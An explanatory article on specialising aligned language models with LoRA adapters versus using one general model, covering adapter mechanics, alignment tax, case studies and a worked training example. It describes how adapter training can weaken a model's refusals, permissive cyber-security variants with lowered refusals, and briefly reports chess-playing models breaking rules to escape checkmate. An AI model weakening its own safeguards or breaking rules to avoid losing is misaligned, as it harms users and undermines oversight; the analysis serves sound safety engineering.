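# Specialising an aligned language model with adapters, or using one general model

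## What an adapter changes in an aligned model

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on top of an existing language model to change how the model behaves. The model's own weights stay frozen, so removing the adapter restores the original model. An insurer with a general assistant might train one adapter to draft claims letters in the house style and another to sort incoming mail. It could instead train no adapters and steer the same model with written instructions, reference documents and tools.

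The choice between specialising a model with adapters and using one general model depends partly on cost and accuracy. Safety matters too, because the underlying model has usually been trained to follow instructions, answer honestly and refuse seriously harmful requests, and an adapter changes the computation that produces those behaviours.

### Pretraining and alignment

A language model is a collection of numbers, called weights, most of them arranged in matrices. The model turns each token of text (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers. Each layer in turn multiplies these lists by its matrices, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a large body of text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Schulman (2025), in *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the company Thinking Machines Lab,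 says the leading models have more than a trillion weights and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens.

A pretrained model has learned to continue text rather than to do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-step method for changing this, applied to GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model. First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. In the final step, reinforcement learning, the language model produced answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model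 trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 (a parameter, or weight, is a single trainable number).

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) calls an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, which is the usual shorthand for the goal of alignment.

Training an adapter adjusts the same matrices that carry grammar, arithmetic and everything else the model learned, with no part reserved for the new behaviour. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety occupied a separate part of the weights in five Llama and Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted the pretrained weights from the aligned weights to find the directions in which alignment had moved the model most. Then they trained the aligned models further, on maths problems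 in one run and harmful answers in another, and kept only the part of each update along those directions. Compared with keeping random directions, this made the maths update improve maths more and the harmful update increase harmfulness more. When they mixed harmful examples into the maths data and removed those directions from the resulting update, harmfulness fell, but so did maths accuracy. The experiments cover only linear directions in fairly small models, so a more complicated separation could still exist. In practice, someone training an adapter can't simply mark off the "safety weights" and train around them.

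### How LoRA works

In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) brought adapters from computer vision to language models. They inserted two small modules into every layer of BERT, Google's 2018 text model. Each module compressed the layer's output to a short list of numbers, transformed it and expanded it again. The adapted model averaged 80.0 on nine language-understanding tests, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights further. Handling all nine tests took 1.3 times BERT's parameters with adapters, compared with nine times using a separate fully fine-tuned copy for each test.

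The inserted modules slow the network down because they run in sequence with the rest of it. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports a delay of 20 to 30% on a GPT-2 model handling one short input at a time. Its method, low-rank adaptation, puts the new weights beside the old matrices, where they need not add any delay. LoRA is now the most common adapter. The word "adapter" still covers the whole family, which *Adapters* (2023), a description of a software library, defines by its small number of trained parameters and its modularity.

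Take one weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. It receives a list x of k numbers and returns Wx, a list of d numbers. LoRA replaces W with

W' = W + γBA

where A is a matrix with r rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and γ is a fixed scaling constant. The developer picks r, the rank, and keeps it far smaller than d or k. The input now takes two routes. On the old one it meets W as before. On the new one, A reduces the k numbers to r numbers, B expands those to d numbers, and the model adds the result, scaled by γ, to Wx.

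Everything the adapter adds at this matrix therefore passes through r numbers, where r is the rank. At rank 1, the adapter measures one feature of the input and adds one fixed pattern to the output, scaled by that measurement. At rank 16, it does this with sixteen pairs of features and patterns.

Before training, the developer fills A with random values and B with zeros, so the product BA is zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the base model. Training updates only A and B, while the weights of the shared base model stay frozen.

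A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × 4,096 weights in each of A and B, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the matrix's count. Doubling the rank doubles the number of adapter weights. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 80 layers, each with seven matrices that a developer might adapt.

A trained adapter can run in two ways. The operator can keep A and B separate, so one copy of the base model in memory can serve many adapters at once, and removing an adapter only requires leaving out the BA term. (A variant called activated LoRA applies the term only to text after a trigger sequence.) Alternatively, the operator can fold the adapter in by computing W' once and storing it in place of W. The folded model runs exactly as fast as the base model but can't switch adapters as easily. To undo the folding, the operator subtracts γBA, or restores a saved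 copy of W to avoid rounding errors.

Being able to remove the adapter is a limited safeguard, because it guarantees the model's behaviour only when the adapter is off. When the adapter is on, the frozen weights W are unchanged but the model computes with W', so the base model's safety tests no longer describe what users get.

### Three arrangements

The simplest arrangement is one general model with unchanged weights, fitted to a particular use only through the text it receives, such as instructions, examples, documents and tool results. For example, Askell and colleagues gave pretrained models a 4,600-word prompt of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. None of the conversations included a refusal, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour, and the larger ones lost little or no ability.

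Putting material in a model's prompt has a different effect from training the model on it. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with the numbers from 1 to 63. A model prompted with the list will give 64 a very high probability as the next token. A model trained on the list will not give 64 a high probability at the start of a new text, though it will quickly pick up the pattern if the text begins to count. The prompt gives the model something to respond to, while training changes the probabilities it assigns to text in general, and this change lasts until someone removes the weights that carry it. A prompt also takes up room in the model's limited context and uses computation whenever the model has to process it.

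In the second arrangement, one base model has several adapters, and either the operator or a router (a component that assigns requests to adapters) decides which one to use. The adapted model still takes instructions, so this arrangement supplements prompting.

The third is a set of separate specialist models, each with a full set of weights. This gives the most freedom in training and takes by far the most storage. Hu and colleagues estimate that a hundred versions of GPT-3 would take about 35 terabytes as separate models, compared with about 354 gigabytes as one 350-gigabyte base model with a hundred adapters. The distinction between the two arrangements depends partly on how the model is deployed. An adapter that is merged into the base model's weights and shipped as a complete model counts as a specialist for testing and maintenance.

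### Adding a task, or supplying the alignment

Most adapters are task adapters, which add a task, a subject area, a style or a persona to an already aligned base model. The concern is how the adapter affects that alignment.

A safety adapter, by contrast, supplies some or all of the safe behaviour itself. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues at Apple (2025) run small networks alongside a base model and feed them its internal activations. Some of these networks flag harmful content, and others shift the model's output towards safer answers. The researchers argue that ordinary alignment training entangles safety with general instruction-following, so a developer who needs to fix a newly discovered weakness has to retrain and redeploy the whole model. A developer can update a separate adapter on its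 own schedule, but an operator who unloads it, deliberately or by mistake, loses the protection it gave.

The other argument for a safety adapter is the alignment tax, the loss of ability on ordinary tasks that alignment training causes. The term was originally somewhat broader. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces it to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the EA Forum's entry lists as further reading a 2017 piece by Yudkowsky on the development time that aligning an AI would add. Askell and colleagues measured the tax by running the same tests with and without their prompt. Small models wrote worse code with the prompt, while the two largest, at 13 and 52 billion parameters, wrote somewhat better code. On a word-prediction test, models of every size did slightly worse with the prompt.

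Ouyang and colleagues also found that their aligned models did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension, commonsense and translation, and they recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the last step of training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that small models did much worse after alignment. Models of 13 and 52 billion parameters showed "alignment bonuses", doing better on questions asked without examples in the prompt and equally well on questions with them.

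Those results are now old, and they do not show that large models can be aligned without losing ability. Recent work on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, again reports a loss. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines this "safety tax" as the drop in a model's reasoning performance from before safety training to after it, and counts the tax as zero if there is no drop. The training data seem to matter a great deal. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the tax to safety examples written by other models or by people, whose text differs from what the model in training would produce. Reworking the examples to match that model's own output improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% on one dataset and 21.2% on another, compared with plain training on the originals. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026)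 treats the loss as a kind of forgetting and tries to steer safety updates away from the directions that matter for general ability. This will probably reduce the tax more often than it eliminates it, because safety and general ability were so entangled in the experiments of Ponkshe and colleagues.

### Why a small adapter can have a large effect

The 0.78% figure measures how many numbers training adjusts, not how much the weights change. The product BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so folding it in can alter every one of the 16,777,216 weights. Its rank limits how many independent directions the change has, but not its size. The change also acts on every token, at every layer the developer chose to adapt.

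Hu and colleagues compared a rank-4 update with the matrix it modified, halfway up GPT-3. The matrix had an overall size of 61.95 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and the update had a size of 6.91, about a ninth as much. But in the four directions where the update acted, the original matrix had a size of only 0.32, so the update was about 21.5 times as strong there. The directions were not arbitrary, since the matrix had a size of just 0.02 in random ones. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that the adapter amplifies features that pretraining had learned but left weak. One matrix in one model is weak evidence for a general rule, but it does show that an update can be small overall and still dominate in the directions where it acts.

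*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) provides a more extreme case. It shrinks LoRA to a handful of trained numbers, shared across many matrices, that control fixed combinations of each matrix's own main directions. Reinforcement learning on 13 such numbers (26 bytes) raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 76% to 91%. Training 13 numbers to imitate worked answers instead raised it to only 83%.

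A method for solving word problems cannot fit in 26 bytes. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for instance towards longer working. Consistent with this, the untrained model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K in a second set of experiments with a different set-up, so part of the headline gain may come from how the question is asked. Even there, training 13 parameters raised the average over six maths benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%. The finding covers only maths, Llama models barely improved with fewer than five parameters, and Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

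Schulman points out that training after pretraining uses little data compared with the trillions of weights it adjusts, and finds that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at small ranks. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely used training library, explains that reinforcement learning extracts roughly one bit of information per episode, so a small number of parameters can hold what is learned. Large bodies of new material may require a higher rank. Hu and colleagues do not expect a small rank to suffice for a language that was missing from pretraining, for example.

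Small adapters are best at changing how a model uses knowledge it already has, and refusal is largely that kind of behaviour. An aligned model may well have the knowledge to produce a harmful answer but refuse to give it. Ouyang and colleagues used some tens of thousands of prompts for alignment, a tiny amount compared with pretraining data, so shifting the resulting behaviour probably doesn't take a large number of weights. Refusals can also weaken unintentionally, after further training on entirely harmless data.

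## Which uses suit an adapter and which suit a general model

Any adapter may weaken the base model's refusals, and someone has to test and maintain it. It therefore makes sense to start with a general model and good instructions, and to train an adapter only if that model, properly set up, still falls short in a way that training can fix. Apple (2025) similarly advised app developers to explore its on-device 3-billion-parameter base model thoroughly and to consider an adapter only for "entirely new skills". *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that these companies also generally tried easier options first.

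### From instructions to an adapter

The work goes in this order:

1. Write the test. Collect a few hundred real requests, agree on what counts as a good answer, and keep these requests out of all prompts and training data. A score of 50% on 100 requests has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and on 400 requests about 5.
2. Set up the general model as well as possible, with clear instructions, a few worked examples, the relevant documents and whatever tools the job needs.
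3. Sort the remaining failures by cause. If the model lacked a fact, improve the retrieval (the search that puts documents into the prompt). If it miscalculated, give it a calculator or a database query. If the answer was right but the layout was wrong, restrict the output in software. If two colleagues read the instruction differently, rewrite it.
4. Look at what is left. Training can help where the model had the information and a clear instruction but kept making the same kind of mistake, or where it answered well but too slowly or at too high a price. Training also needs a supply of correct examples and a task that will stay the same for months.
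5. Train the adapter and compare it with the best set-up from step 2, both on the test and on the other things users will ask for.

The final comparison is easy to get wrong, because almost any alternative will beat a general model with a careless prompt. The best general model may also differ from the adapter's base model. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI will no longer let its last self-serve fine-tuning customers create new training jobs, so a developer who wants an adapter will usually have to train it on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The choice is then often between a smaller open model with an adapter and a frontier model with a good prompt.

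C3 AI, a business software company, found that retrieval and tools were not enough for models to code well with its proprietary Type System, which does not appear in public training data. According to Lorica, models given retrieved documentation passed only 11% of the company's internal coding evaluation. Agents and tools brought frontier models to around 60%, but each response then took roughly two minutes. Lorica concludes that the models had the information available but had not really learned how C3's system worked. C3 now trains its own model for this work. The figures come from the company's test of its own product, but they show how much tools can improve results before any training, and what kind of gap remains.

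Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, had a worse experience with adapters. Lorica, who interviewed its chief technology officer, Joel Hron, reports that the company started with commercial models and fairly simple LoRA training. The models improved on the target tasks but their other abilities deteriorated, which a team testing only the target tasks would have missed. Lorica gives no figures, so the account is evidence that the damage happens in practice, but little evidence of its size.

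The company then went much further than an adapter. It continued pretraining an open Qwen model on 200 billion tokens and put it through several further stages of training. About 30 scientists and engineers did the core work, and more than 3,000 in-house legal and tax experts were available to help. The final training run cost less than $450,000 in computing, but Hron estimates that the whole two-year effort cost about $40 million. Even with this much specialist data and money, the company uses the resulting model for only 5 to 10% of the AI workload in CoCounsel, its legal assistant, mainly for the narrow, high-volume job of reviewing large sets of contracts. Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's models and some smaller ones do the rest, so most of the work still goes to general models.

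### Where adapters gain the most

Shekar and Krishnan (2026), in *Adaptive Minds*, measured how unevenly the benefits fall. They trained LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, for nine narrow tasks and for mathematical reasoning, using a shared recipe. An automatic scorer accepted only answers in exactly the required form. These are some of the results:

| Task | Test items | Base model | With adapter |
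|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 250 | 86.0% | 88.0% |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 500 | 69.2% | 67.2% |
| Quantum programming | 151 | 10.6% | 15.2% |
| Shell commands | 606 | 8.4% | 17.3% |
| Database queries in SQL | 300 | 12.3% | 41.7% |
| Finding and redacting personal data | 100 | 2.7% | 79.0% |
| Labelling legal clauses (LEDGAR) | 100 | 0.0% | 84.0% |

Where the base model was already strong, the adapter changed the score by 2 points up or down, which Shekar and Krishnan consider within the normal variation between training runs. Where the base model was weak, the adapter raised the score by 4.6 to 84 points.

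The largest gain, on the legal clauses, needs the most caution because the base model scored zero partly for answering with labels such as "E1" when the required format was a number such as 98. Shekar and Krishnan describe this improvement, and those of the adapters for two database query languages, as learning a format. A few examples in the prompt, or software that permits only valid labels, might have recovered some of these points without training.

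The gains also mostly failed to transfer to other tasks. Shekar and Krishnan tried adapters on other adapters' tasks, and in seven of nine pairings the benefit was essentially zero. In a separate test of four adapters on a 9-billion-parameter model, they report just one clear gain within an adapter's own field: a finance adapter raised accuracy on 150 finance questions from 66% to 70%. Even that gain is doubtful, since the 95% confidence intervals, 58 to 73% and 62 to 77%, mostly overlap. Each adapter was trained only once, and nearly all the large gains come from one small model, whose gaps a frontier model may not share.

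### Uses that suit an adapter

An adapter most clearly suits a narrow function that runs very often and has an output someone can check. IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* describes libraries of adapters for such functions, including one that checks whether a response meets a list of requirements. On IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions, IBM's Granite 4.1 3B model reached 51% balanced accuracy at this task when prompted and 84% with the adapter.

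Balanced accuracy averages how often the checker is right about responses that meet the requirements and how often it is right about those that don't. Random guessing gives 50%, so the prompted model was hardly better than chance, and the adapter gave it an ability it more or less lacked. IBM Research also claims that adapters like this let a small model match large general ones at narrow tasks, but the 84% comes from a comparison with the same 3-billion-parameter model, so it isn't evidence for that. An ordinary program can check many of IFEval's requirements exactly, such as a minimum word count. The adapter is more useful for requirements that code can't check, such as whether a letter is courteous.

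A function like this has a safety advantage too. If the software accepts only "yes" or "no" from the adapter, harmful instructions can't reach a user even if the model's refusals have weakened. The remaining risk is a wrong verdict, which the developer can measure on labelled examples.

An earlier IBM library, described in *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025), applies the same approach to answering questions from documents. It contains five LoRA adapters trained for Granite 3.2 8B. One rewrites the user's latest question so that it makes sense on its own, and another checks whether the retrieved passages can answer it. After the model answers, a third estimates how likely the answer is to be right, a fourth flags sentences the passages may not support, and a fifth adds citations.

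The most useful results are for the adapter that rewrites users' questions before a search. A customer who has been discussing a home policy might ask "Does it cover hail?", which is nearly useless as a search query. The adapter turns it into a full question about hail damage under that policy. Danilevsky and colleagues tested this on 842 questions from a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, and measured the share of relevant passages that appeared in the top 20 search results. The share was 67% without rewriting, 72% with rewriting by the older general model Mixtral 8x7B, 76% with the adapter, and 75% with human rewriters. On the 260 questions that depended on earlier conversation, it was 44% without rewriting, 57% with Mixtral, and 66% with either the adapter or human rewriters.

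These are good results for a small model, though the comparison somewhat favoured the adapter. Its training conversations used a document collection that is also part of the benchmark, and Danilevsky and colleagues compared it with Mixtral rather than a well-prompted Granite. A developer repeating the comparison today should include a current general model.

The certainty adapter suits training for a different reason. It answers with one of ten percentages, from 5% to 95%, and the aim is for about 75% of the answers it marks "75%" to be correct. The score depends on what this particular model tends to get right, which is hard to put into an instruction. For the same reason, Danilevsky and colleagues warn against using the adapter on other models' answers.

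#### Small devices and private data

A phone has room for a small language model but not for a frontier one, and a small model has more weaknesses for an adapter to correct. Apple uses an adapter in a feature that creates a calendar event from a photo of a flyer. Its testers collected photos of flyers taken in many surroundings and from many angles, and checked whether the feature extracted details such as the date and location. The task is narrow, and a wrong date is easy to spot. Apple also used adapters to recover quality lost in compressing the on-device model's weights to about 2 bits each. Outside developers could train rank-32 adapters with Apple's toolkit, but had to retrain them for every new version of the base model.

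Organisations that can't send their data to an outside provider are in a similar position, since they have to run the model themselves. *When Smaller Models Win* (Rosenblat, 2026) names Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemma 4 26B and GPT-OSS 20B as capable models that fit on one consumer graphics card, at least when compressed. Privacy is a reason to run one of these models locally, but doesn't by itself justify adapting it. A hospital, for example, should still try instructions before training an adapter, though it will probably find more shortfalls than it would with a frontier model.

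Removing personal details from documents is a natural candidate for an adapter, because the organisation can't send the unredacted documents out. In *Adaptive Minds*, the redaction adapter raised the share of outputs that met a strict standard from 2.7% to 79%, on a model small enough for a single server card. About a fifth of the outputs still failed that standard, so a person would have to check them. An adapter can also memorise passages from its training documents, so the organisation should guard the adapter file as closely as the documents.

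#### Formats and house policies

If the output only needs to have a valid format, enforcing that format in software works better than training an adapter. With guided generation, a feature of Apple's developer framework, the developer declares the structure of the answer and the system restricts the model to text that conforms to it. This guarantees the format, whereas an adapter only makes it more likely.

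Software can enforce an output format, but it can't guarantee that the content is right. A claims department may have a sixty-page house style and hundreds of past letters that illustrate it better than the rules do. Including all of this in every prompt takes up context and costs money. An adapter trained on the letters can learn the style, so the material doesn't have to be in each prompt, and a reviewer can compare its drafts with what an experienced colleague would have written. The house style should change slowly, because every revision requires new examples and more training.

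A supplier with many customers often doesn't need to train a separate adapter for each customer's policy. IBM's requirement checker receives the requirements as text along with the response, so one adapter can learn to check responses while each customer's rules stay in a document that the customer can read and change in an afternoon. Separate adapters make sense for customers whose standards can be shown in examples but are hard to write down.

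#### Professionals who need different refusal limits

A security researcher testing a company's defences may need a working attack on a piece of software, and so may a criminal. A general model that refuses the criminal will also refuse some researchers. OpenAI has responded by training variants for people whose identity it has checked. In April, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse fewer legitimate security requests and to handle more security tasks, such as analysing compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI says only that it fine-tuned the model, so it may not have used an adapter, but an adapter that lowers refusals raises the same issues.

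OpenAI gave most approved users its existing models with looser safeguards. It kept the new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest tiers, starting with a limited group of security vendors, organisations and researchers. It also warned that it might limit access where it couldn't see how customers used the model. Its stated reason was that a deliberately permissive model needs tighter control over deployment than a general one.

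By August, OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and added two levels of access, Blue and Red, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Blue covers defensive tasks such as reviewing code and investigating incidents, while Red covers simulated attacks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November, first to a select group of Red customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, so it refuses fewer requests but has a new limit on what it does.

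OpenAI's competitors have shown that vetted users don't always need a separate model. According to Shao, Google gives vetted defenders its frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, without the cyber guardrails, and Anthropic's Glasswing programme makes available capabilities that its public models might block. If the restriction is in a filter outside the model, the operator can switch it off for approved users without changing the weights. Training is necessary only when the model itself refuses or the professionals need skills it lacks.

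OpenAI keeps its weights on its own servers and can cut off a customer. A developer who trains a permissive adapter for an open-weight model has less control, because the adapter is a small file that works for anyone who has a copy and the base model. The developer should store the file securely and use the login system to control who can use the adapter. They shouldn't rely on a router that grants access based on the text of a request, since anyone can type that they are a security researcher.

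### Small specialists against frontier models

Rosenblat argues more broadly that specialised models often beat general ones at the specialised model's own task. He cites LiteResearcher, a 4-billion-parameter model that beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some search benchmarks, and another model of that size that researchers trained to outperform the GPT-5 series in a few negotiating situations, such as agreeing a salary. He gives no scores for either. Both comparisons are with general models from 2025, and OpenAI is due to shut down the original GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. These results show that a small specialised model could beat the frontier models of 2025 at a few tasks, but a developer would have to rerun the comparison with current models to know whether it still can.

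OpenAI more recently compared GPT-6 Cyber with GPT-6 Astra, its general model of the same generation, and found the specialist better at most cyber tasks. The specialist here is a variant of a frontier model, not a small model. Shao also reports that researchers using GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. That increase reflects both specialisation and a newer generation of model, so developers can't use it to measure the effect of specialisation alone.

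Rosenblat concludes, in an article that O'Reilly republished, that the best tool for a problem is often not the most general one. His main example is chess. General language models have seen a great many games in their training data, yet ChatGPT and some of its competitors would break the rules a few moves into a game to escape checkmate. Stockfish, a free chess program, outplays any human and has run on ordinary home computers since 2008. Rosenblat argues that language models play worse because nearly all of their parameters and training went into abilities that are useless in chess.

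That is right, but Stockfish is a search program, not an adapted language model, so the example mainly supports giving a general model a chess program to call. A newer experiment at Princeton supports the same conclusion. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes Queen, a 4-billion-parameter model that contains a network taken from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network processes the board position, and a small language model turns its output into a move and an explanation. Queen has a rating of 2697 on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. Without the engine network, the language model rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. The engine network alone rated 2987, higher than the combination. Training was worthwhile because it let the language model explain the engine's choices in words, but the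 playing strength came from the engine network.

For an insurer, the program that calculates premiums is the equivalent of the chess engine. Letting the model run that program would take less time to set up and give more accurate results than training an adapter to imitate it.

### Uses that suit a general model

Open-ended help is hard to specialise for because nobody can list the requests in advance. Rosenblat cites Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla, who says general models make particular sense early in a company's life, while it is still working out what the problem is. Experimenting with the most capable model available helps a team discover what it needs. The team can later use its logs from that period to test an adapter, and perhaps to train it.

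Requests that cross subjects cause trouble even when each subject has an adapter. One insurance claim may include a medical report, a builder's estimate and a threat to sue. Shekar and Krishnan saw this kind of mismatch when they sent graduate-level science questions, for which they had trained no adapter, to whichever adapter seemed closest. Accuracy fell 20.7 points below the unadapted model's. They attribute the drop to adapters answering in a form the scorer rejected. When the base model consulted the adapters and wrote the final answer itself, it came within 1.3 points of its unaided score.

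Facts that change are better kept in documents the model can retrieve than in an adapter. An adapter trained on a price list in March still reflects the March prices in June, and finding and correcting one price in its weights is far harder than editing a file. Lorica recommends retrieval for information that changes or is too large to train into the weights. With retrieval, the model can also cite a source, and the operator can show different documents to different users.

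A shortage of examples is another reason to stay with prompting. If a team has fifty good examples, it can put ten in the prompt and keep forty for testing. If it trained an adapter on all fifty, it would have none left to test whether the adapter works. Even for a task as limited as rewriting questions, Danilevsky and colleagues relied on conversations written by human contractors, including some where the question should be left unchanged.

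The remaining use, judgement in situations the instructions don't cover, is the hardest to test. An adapter learns from examples of situations that somebody anticipated. If a customer mentions suicide to a claims assistant trained on routine letters, the assistant's response depends on how much of the base model's broader training remains. Giving instructions to an unadapted model leaves that training intact.

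### One standard for everyone, or local ones

OpenAI has made this kind of judgement central to its plans for general models. In October 2026 it revised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to act sensibly when instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The Model Spec is now based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within both sets of limits.

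The main attraction of a common standard is that people know what to expect. A customer moving from one application to another meets the same limits, and an outside auditor can test one model instead of hundreds. If researchers find a weakness, the developer can fix it for everybody. If forty customers each have their own adapter, somebody has to run forty sets of tests and repeat them whenever the base model changes.

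One objection to a general model is that a single company decides what is acceptable for everybody. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* partly answers this. It argues that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one its models should pursue on their own initiative. Models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. If OpenAI instead trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions very broadly. The chain of command leaves a lot to developers and users, but OpenAI still sets the outer limits and controls the training that shapes what the model does when no instruction applies.

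Publishing a standard also doesn't guarantee that a model meets it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI acknowledged its current models did not yet fully reflect the revised Spec and that it was still exploring training methods to improve this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, calls the earlier version solid but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach neither the model nor the reader what to do in difficult cases. Users most want to know what to expect in those cases, but a single audit of a general model can't cover them all either, and any fault it misses reaches every customer.

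Supporters of local adapters point out that legitimate rules differ. Two countries may have different laws on what a pharmacist can tell a patient, and a forum for trauma survivors has good reasons to moderate jokes that a comedy forum would allow. Lorica reports that Reddit wanted a model that understood community behaviour and the context of moderation decisions. Reddit adopted a customised model that took over work from several earlier ones, and reports that it now misses fewer threats. So even a company with thousands of communities found a reason to consolidate, supplying the differences between communities as context.

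Local adapters are risky because they copy whatever is in their examples. If an insurer trains one on ten years of decisions by adjusters who were quicker to doubt claims from certain neighbourhoods, the adapter will probably reproduce that bias, even though no policy ever mentioned neighbourhoods. A regulator could read and object to a written instruction, but nobody can find the bias by reading the adapter's weights, so it will come to light only if someone thinks to test for it. The insurer is also badly placed to notice, because the adapter's decisions match those of its own staff.

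For that reason, local rules should stay in written instructions wherever the model can follow them, within limits that no customer can change. This gives up some accuracy where examples would teach the rule better. If the measured shortfall is large enough to justify an adapter, the people who approve it should include test cases that the customer did not choose. They should check how the adapter treats the people affected by its decisions, such as claimants and patients, as well as whether the customer's staff like its answers.

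## Training a task adapter

Suppose a benefits office has an assistant that answers claimants' questions from retrieved guidance. Staff want every reply to have four lines: the answer, the rule behind it, the next step and the deadline. Software already enforces this format, but the model still cites the wrong paragraph or leaves out an exception, even with clear instructions and worked examples in the prompt. The office decides to train a LoRA adapter on an aligned 8-billion-parameter model that it runs itself. The office and its data are invented, but the training settings come from published experiments.

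### Writing the examples

The office starts by writing a page describing the behaviour it wants and where that behaviour should stop. Suppose a claimant asks whether to report a rent rise on 3 May, and the retrieved guidance includes paragraph 4.2, which allows 28 days. The model should answer yes, cite paragraph 4.2, tell the claimant to send the new tenancy agreement next, and give the deadline as 31 May. Two members of staff then use the page to answer the same twenty requests separately. Wherever their answers differ, the office adds a sentence to the page.

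The training set also has to cover requests that don't call for the usual answer:

| Request | Examples | Wanted response |
|---|---|---|
| A claim question the guidance answers | 2,100 | Four lines, citing the rule |
| A claim question the guidance doesn't answer | 300 | Four lines, with no rule cited and a referral to a caseworker |
| Something else, such as translating a letter | 300 | What the base model would have written |
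| Help with hiding income, or seeing a neighbour's claim | 150 | A short refusal in the base model's own style |
| A message from someone in distress | 150 | The base model's response without the four lines, plus an emergency contact |

If the office trained only on the first row, nothing in the training data would keep the adapter from answering a suicidal claimant with four lines and a deadline. For the last three rows, the office runs the base model and keeps the answers that staff approve. These examples help preserve the model's other behaviour, but they don't guarantee that it will still refuse what the base model refuses.

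Writing 2,100 good answers by hand is slow. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), a paper from the AI infrastructure company Baseten, describes a quicker method. A model drafts an answer, an evaluator grades it and explains what is wrong, and the model revises it until the answer passes. The office can do the same with a checklist, but staff should still read a sample, because every error the checklist misses goes into the training data.

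The office also sets aside 300 requests for validation, to choose between versions, and 400 for a final test. It keeps all of a claimant's messages in the same set, since otherwise the test would contain near-copies of the training data. It leaves one subject, such as overpayments, out of training. If the adapter does well on that subject, it has learned how to use the guidance and not just the answers to common questions.

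### Demonstrations, preferences and rewards

In supervised training, the model receives the request and the guidance, and training raises the probability of each token in the approved answer. The loss for a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 1 bit. The loss covers only the answer, so the model doesn't learn to write claimants' questions. This method suits anything staff can demonstrate, including formats, house styles and labels.

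For tone or caution, people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. For a request x with a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss is

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ) − log( π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ) ] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that a frozen reference model gives to the same answer. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant the developer picks. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. With an adapter, the reference can be the same model with the adapter switched off, so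 the developer doesn't need a second copy of the model.

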